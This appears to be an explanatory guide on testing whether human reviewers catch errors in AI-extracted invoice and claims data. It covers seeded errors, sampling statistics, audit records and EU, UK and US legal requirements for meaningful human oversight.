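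The organisation also needs a rule for disagreements between readers. If either reader's change automatically stands, their false corrections add up. With 900 correct values and a false correction rate of 1% for each reader, about 18 correct values would end up wrong, compared with 9 for a single reader. A better rule is to have someone check the disputed value against the page again, ideally someone who hasn't seen either answer.

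### Rule errors need different help

Having the same reviewer or a second one reread the page does little to catch errors in the tax booking, because the page doesn't show whether the buyer can reclaim the tax. Listing the rules on the screen isn't enough either, since the workers in the emissions experiment had them on screen throughout. It might work better to replace the general instruction to check the booking with a specific question, "Can the buyer reclaim the tax on this invoice?" If the reviewer answers yes, the software books 4,200.00 as the cost and records the 840.00 of tax separately.

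The reviewer then has to know only one fact, without working out its consequences. This is an inference from how the workers failed, so an organisation should test it before relying on it. A question that needs an answer is harder to ignore than a fixed reminder like the one Bo and colleagues tested, though a reviewer who answers yes 100 times in a row may stop thinking about the question. If the answer is the same for every invoice from a supplier, the buyer should store the answer and let the software apply the rule.

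Training probably matters most for the cases that such questions can't cover. The radiologists' results suggest that experience helps people resist wrong advice, and the medical education review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Neither finding shows that a short course would have the same effect. In the emissions experiment, the time workers spent on the tutorial was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

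Training reviewers on the organisation's own missed errors seems more promising than giving them general warnings about AI. A reviewer could work through 20 old invoices that colleagues had approved with a wrong booking, and find out after each one which rule applied. Invoices with unusual tax treatment should still go to someone in accounting who knows the rules, even if every extracted value has a high confidence score.

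## Testing the checkpoint and meeting legal duties

An organisation can't tell from its correction log whether typed entry, a second reader or better questions helped, because the log leaves out the errors that reviewers missed. To find those errors, someone has to know the right value independently of the reviewer.

The most practical way to test reviewers is to plant known errors among the values they check. For values accepted automatically, someone should reread a random sample from the page without seeing what the software extracted. Laws in the EU, the UK and some US states require human involvement in certain decisions about people. They set conditions for the reviewer's competence, authority and information, but none of the laws in this section requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

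### What to count

Besides caught errors, missed errors and false corrections, Lonkar's framework includes a fourth outcome, escalation, in which the reviewer passes an unclear case to someone else. Here are the 1,000 reviewed values from the hypothetical month again, with some escalations included.

| | Changed | Accepted | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | 76 | 18 | 6 | 100 |
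| Right values | 5 | 881 | 14 | 900 |

The catch rate is 76% if escalated errors are not counted as caught and 82% if they are. Reporting escalations separately is better, because otherwise a reviewer who escalated everything would have a perfect catch rate. Someone also has to track each escalated case to its final decision, because if a specialist accepts two of the six escalated errors, the checkpoint has missed those two as well.

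A reviewer can notice an error and still enter the wrong correction. If a reviewer changes an incorrect due date of 14 September to 4 October, which is also wrong, the error counts towards both the catch rate and the residual error rate. The test therefore has to compare the final value with the right one, not just record that the reviewer made a change.

### Why approval rates and times mislead

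Most review software reports how often people approve the machine's values and how long they take. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 values, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 80 | 45 |
| Right values changed | 5 | 40 |
| Values approved | 915 | 915 |
| Wrong values after review | 25 | 95 |

Reviewers A and B both agree with the software 91.5% of the time, but B leaves almost four times as many wrong values as A. Time per document doesn't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones either, as the emissions experiment showed.

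Extreme cases can still show up in these figures. If about 10% of the values in a queue are wrong and a reviewer approves 99.5% of them, the reviewer has changed only 5 values in 1,000 and must have missed at least 95 of the 100 errors. But it is hard to tell from a normal approval rate whether a reviewer is catching errors.

### Planting known errors

A test with seeded errors could work like this:

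1. Two people confirm the values on a set of old documents against the source pages.
2. Someone replaces some of the right values with errors the system has made before. Each gets the confidence score, marks and source link that the system would have given it.
3. The software mixes these documents into the ordinary queue, with a tag that reviewers can't see.
4. After the review, the software restores the right values before any later step can use the wrong ones.

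If reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, the catch rate is 75%. With so few errors, chance alone could move the result by several points. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true rate:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 75% of 60 seeded errors (p = 0.75, n = 60), the 95% confidence range (z = 1.96) is about 63% to 84%. A test of this size can rule out a catch rate of 95%, but it can't show that a new screen raised the rate from 75% to 80%. Reliably detecting that increase would take about 1,100 seeded errors on each screen.

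The overall figure also depends on which errors the organisation plants. Suppose the 60 errors are evenly divided among the four types on the example invoice:

| Seeded error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misread digit | 14 of 15 |
| Wrong date selected | 13 of 15 |
| Lost table row | 12 of 15 |
| Wrong tax booking | 6 of 15 |

If half of the errors in real work are wrong tax bookings, 30% are wrong dates, and misread digits and lost rows make up 10% each, the expected catch rate is 63%, not 75%. The catch rates for individual error types are rough, since catching six out of 15 errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 20% to 64%.

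Realistic errors are hard to make. A program that changes digits at random will produce totals that no reader would believe, so the catch rate will look too good. Past errors are better, but if they all come from reviewers' corrections, the test set contains only errors that reviewers caught. It should also include errors found later, for example when a supplier complained.

Too many seeded errors can also change the reviewer behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. If a queue contains 10 real errors a month, planting 60 in one month makes errors seven times as common and therefore easier to find. Planting 10 a month for six months only doubles the monthly total. The same documents should contain plenty of values confirmed to be correct, so that the test also measures false corrections.

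Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not where. People who later discover a secret test have good reason to feel deceived, even though it may give a more natural result the first time. Test results are a poor basis for judging individuals. If six reviewers each see 10 planted errors and all have a true catch rate of 75%, there is a 39% chance that at least one catches half or fewer. Tying pay to the score would also encourage reviewers to reject anything that looks like a test.

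### Rereading accepted values

Seeded errors don't cover values that are accepted automatically, without review. To check those, the organisation has a person type a random sample of them from the page, as in double entry. The same procedure works for values that a reviewer has approved, as long as the second person doesn't know the reviewer's decision.

A sample without any errors doesn't prove that there are none. If 1% of all accepted values were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. Lonkar gives the general formula for the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample:

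upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a random sample of 300 accepted values contains no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. That would allow up to 90 errors among the 9,000 values accepted in the hypothetical month. The actual number was 45, and a sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of missing them all.

| Error rate to rule out | Values needed if none is wrong |
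|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An organisation that wants this assurance for five fields at once needs to check more values, because five separate limits with 95% confidence each don't give 95% confidence in all five together. Lonkar suggests dividing the permitted 5% chance of being wrong among the fields, so that each gets 1%. Ruling out an error rate of 1% then takes 459 clean values per field instead of 299.

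The formula also assumes that the values are independent, but ten values from one blurred scan are not. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of values per document and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same document. If the 300 values come from 30 invoices with ten values each, and ρ is 0.2, they count as about 107 independent values, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 2.8%. Taking one value from each of 300 invoices avoids most of this problem, although invoices from the same supplier can still share an error.

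The person who rereads the page can be wrong too. When the value they type differs from the extracted value, Lonkar wants to know whether someone made a mistake, the page is ambiguous, the field's definition is unclear or the document contradicts itself. If an invoice gives two different due dates, neither reading is an error, and the organisation needs a rule for which date to use.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

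If two reviewers independently check the same batch of values, you can estimate how many errors they both missed without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 35, with 28 errors found by both.

The second reviewer found 28 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or 70%. If that reviewer also found 70% of all the errors in the batch, the 35 they found are 70% of the total:

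estimated total = 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Together the two found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different errors, so about 3 remain. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 47 to about 54. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then catching a second group.

The estimate is too low if the same suggestion misleads both reviewers. Suppose the batch contains another 10 wrong due dates, plausible enough that both reviewers accept them. The reviewers still find 40 and 35 errors with 28 in common, so the formula still gives 50, but the true total is 60 and 13 errors remain instead of 3. The calculation therefore works best when both reviewers type the values from the page before they see the software's version.

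The estimate is also too low when some errors are easier to find than others, because both reviewers find the easy ones. Calculating it separately for digits, dates and bookings reduces this bias. The estimate can also be too high if reviewers report false errors. If each reviewer reports five more errors that are false, and these are all different, the formula gives 45 × 40 / 28 = 64. Someone therefore has to confirm every reported error before it is counted.

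### What to record for each decision

Test results show how the checkpoint performs on average, but when a supplier, a claimant or an auditor disputes a single decision, the organisation has to reconstruct what happened. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article from the vendor CureIS Healthcare, argues that most US health plans can show that someone looked at a case, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation that existed when the person approved it. The distinction is useful, although CureIS has a commercial interest in the argument and the article gives no figures for it.

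For the wrong due date on the example invoice, a sufficient record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Source page | The original scan, stored so that nobody can alter it |
| Parsed representation | The version that the extraction step used |
| Versions of the model, instructions and rules | Those in use on the day |
| Extracted value and score | 14 September, 0.97 |
| Threshold | 0.984 |
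| Other data used | Payment terms on file that day: none |
| What was on the screen | A crop of the date without its label; no mention of 14 October |
| Reviewer's action | Accepted |
| Time | Opened at 10:02:11, accepted at 10:02:15 |
| Later corrections | Changed to 14 October after the supplier complained |

From the line about the screen, the organisation can see that the crop cut off the words "Delivery date" and that the next reviewer will probably make the same mistake. Without that line, this would look like a careless reviewer who took four seconds. Storing a full screenshot for every review takes a lot of space, but it is usually enough to keep the layout version and the list of items displayed.

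The payment terms also belong in the record, because they can change. If the buyer adds the supplier's terms to its files in November, someone reviewing the case in December will wonder why the software didn't check the date against them. Knight makes the same point about contracts, price lists and eligibility data in health insurance, and warns that an organisation can't reliably add such a history later.

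Lonkar would also record a reason code for each action. A short list of codes, such as "misread", "wrong field" and "missing row", lets the team count errors by type later. Choosing a code takes the reviewer a few seconds, so it makes sense to ask for one only when the reviewer changes or escalates a value.

### When to test again

A catch rate of 75% describes a particular model, set of documents, screen and group of reviewers, and a change to any of these can make it out of date.

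| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version, or new instructions to the model | Run the confirmed documents again before the switch, then recalibrate the scores and reread a fresh sample of accepted values |
| New supplier layout, scanner or language | Reread accepted values from the new source separately |
| New screen, threshold or workload | Plant errors again |
| New accounting or claims rule | Plant errors that break the new rule |
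| Falling number of corrections | Plant errors at a low rate and reread accepted values |

The last row is easy to overlook because it looks like good news. If reviewers' corrections drop from 80 a month to 40, the number of errors in the queue may have fallen from 100 to 50, or the catch rate may have fallen from 80% to 40%. The correction log is the same in both cases, but if reviewers still catch about 75% of the seeded errors, the model has probably improved.

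A provider can also update a model without the buyer noticing. The buyer can detect this with little effort by running the same 100 confirmed documents every week and comparing the results. Because the documents never change, a different result suggests the software has changed.

### Which document uses count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Annex III* to the Act lists the uses that qualify, including recruitment, credit decisions, public benefits and asylum applications. Paying a company's invoice is not on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples that help classify systems handling other documents. The table combines these examples with the wording of the annex.

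| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assessing companies' claims for reimbursement of costs | No |
| Filtering job applications | Yes |
| Evaluating whether a person can repay a loan | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting the price of a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Flagging suspicious applications for sickness benefits on behalf of a public authority | Yes, even though a case handler takes over |
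| Summarising medical reports for a decision on public healthcare benefits | Exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Finding incomplete forms so that the applicant can complete them | Possibly exempt |

The point on life and health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims handling, so a private insurer that uses AI to read claims may fall outside it. An organisation that decides on healthcare benefits on behalf of a public authority comes under a different point.

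Adding a reviewer doesn't make a high-risk system low-risk. The draft guidelines treat human involvement as a condition for using such a system lawfully. At most, it can help show that the software's own task is narrow or preparatory. Document extraction may be exempt because the Act gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow task. The exemption doesn't apply if the extraction is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person, or if the system profiles people.

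In the medical reports example, the exemption depends on the case handler going back to the reports. If the review screen shows only the summary and the reports are three clicks away, the organisation will find it harder to argue that the handler reviews them.

According to the draft, a system that scores or ranks input data probably does more than a narrow procedural task. The draft's examples involve judging how useful material is for a decision. A confidence score for whether the software read a date correctly is different, but the wording is broad, so a provider should write down what its scores measure.

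The draft isn't binding, and Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed several duties (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

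### What the AI Act requires of reviewers

The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that uses software to read loan applications is a deployer if it buys the software, and also a provider if it builds the software itself.

The European Commission's online copy of the amended *Article 14* sets out the provider's duties. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't require a second reader for documents.

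The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Six months may be too short for a disputed loan decision, although data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data.

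Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or prescribes a test. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could mean that oversight has to work in practice, but a provider could also read it as requiring certain buttons and instructions. Technical standards might eventually settle this. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards, on quality management, has appeared.

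Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because a reviewer can know about it and still accept an incorrect date such as 14 September. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. In document review, the provider designs the screen and the deployer decides how many cases a person has to review in an hour, and both choices affect how many errors get through.

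Some deployers do much less than Article 26 requires. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that present an organisational chart as their documentation of human oversight. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person has the training or the time to use it.

Some deployers also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment, and that deployers must update their assessment if relevant elements change. A new model or a smaller review team could be such a change, so it makes sense to schedule the update with the new test.

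### When human involvement is meaningful

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

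Suppose an insurer rejects a claim because the software misread the date of a treatment as a day before the policy began. A clerk clicks "confirm" without opening the medical report. Whether Article 22 applies depends on whether that click counts as human involvement. The EU's data protection authorities say in guidelines from 2018 that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The clerk fails to meet at least the last condition.

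A final human review may not be enough if an earlier score effectively decides the case. In a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. An insurer whose reviewers follow nearly every recommendation to reject a claim could face a similar argument.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law and treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but the government can do so by regulation. The Act generally permits automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest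 the outcome. Stricter rules cover health data and other sensitive information, so they are more likely to apply to a medical claim than to a loan application.

### US laws on medical claims

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Insurers must also periodically review the software's performance and outcomes and revise it for accuracy.

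Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight, it requires a medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

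Such denials have to go to a qualified person even if every extracted value has a confidence score of 0.999, so the insurer can't use a confidence threshold to decide who sees the case. Having a clerk check the diagnosis code against the page doesn't meet this requirement either, because that check catches extraction errors, while the law is about the medical judgment that follows. The insurer therefore needs both checkpoints.

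### Does any law require proof that review works?

| Law | Competence | Authority | Information | Test of the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary competence and training | To override or stop the system | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | None prescribed; monitoring and logs required |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Enough to change the decision | To change the decision | All relevant data | None prescribed |
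| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not specified | Involvement must be meaningful | Not specified | None prescribed |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Only this person may deny care | Provider's recommendation, medical history, individual circumstances | None prescribed; periodic review of the software |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director | Independent medical judgment | More than another source's recommendation | None that Knight mentions |

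California comes closest, but its periodic review covers the tool rather than the people checking its output. An insurer could find that its software is 97% accurate without learning whether its physicians catch the errors in the other 3%. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance, so a measured catch rate would be useful evidence that its reviewers do more than approve whatever they are shown.

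A bad test result can create legal duties. Suppose a bank's reviewers catch only 6 of 15 seeded errors in loan applications. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer that has reason to believe the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. Whether a low catch rate is enough to trigger this duty will depend on how many errors reach the reviewers and what happens to the applicants. If the bank avoided testing for this reason, as a cautious lawyer might advise, the errors would still harm applicants, and the bank would have little to show a regulator who asked whether its oversight was effective.
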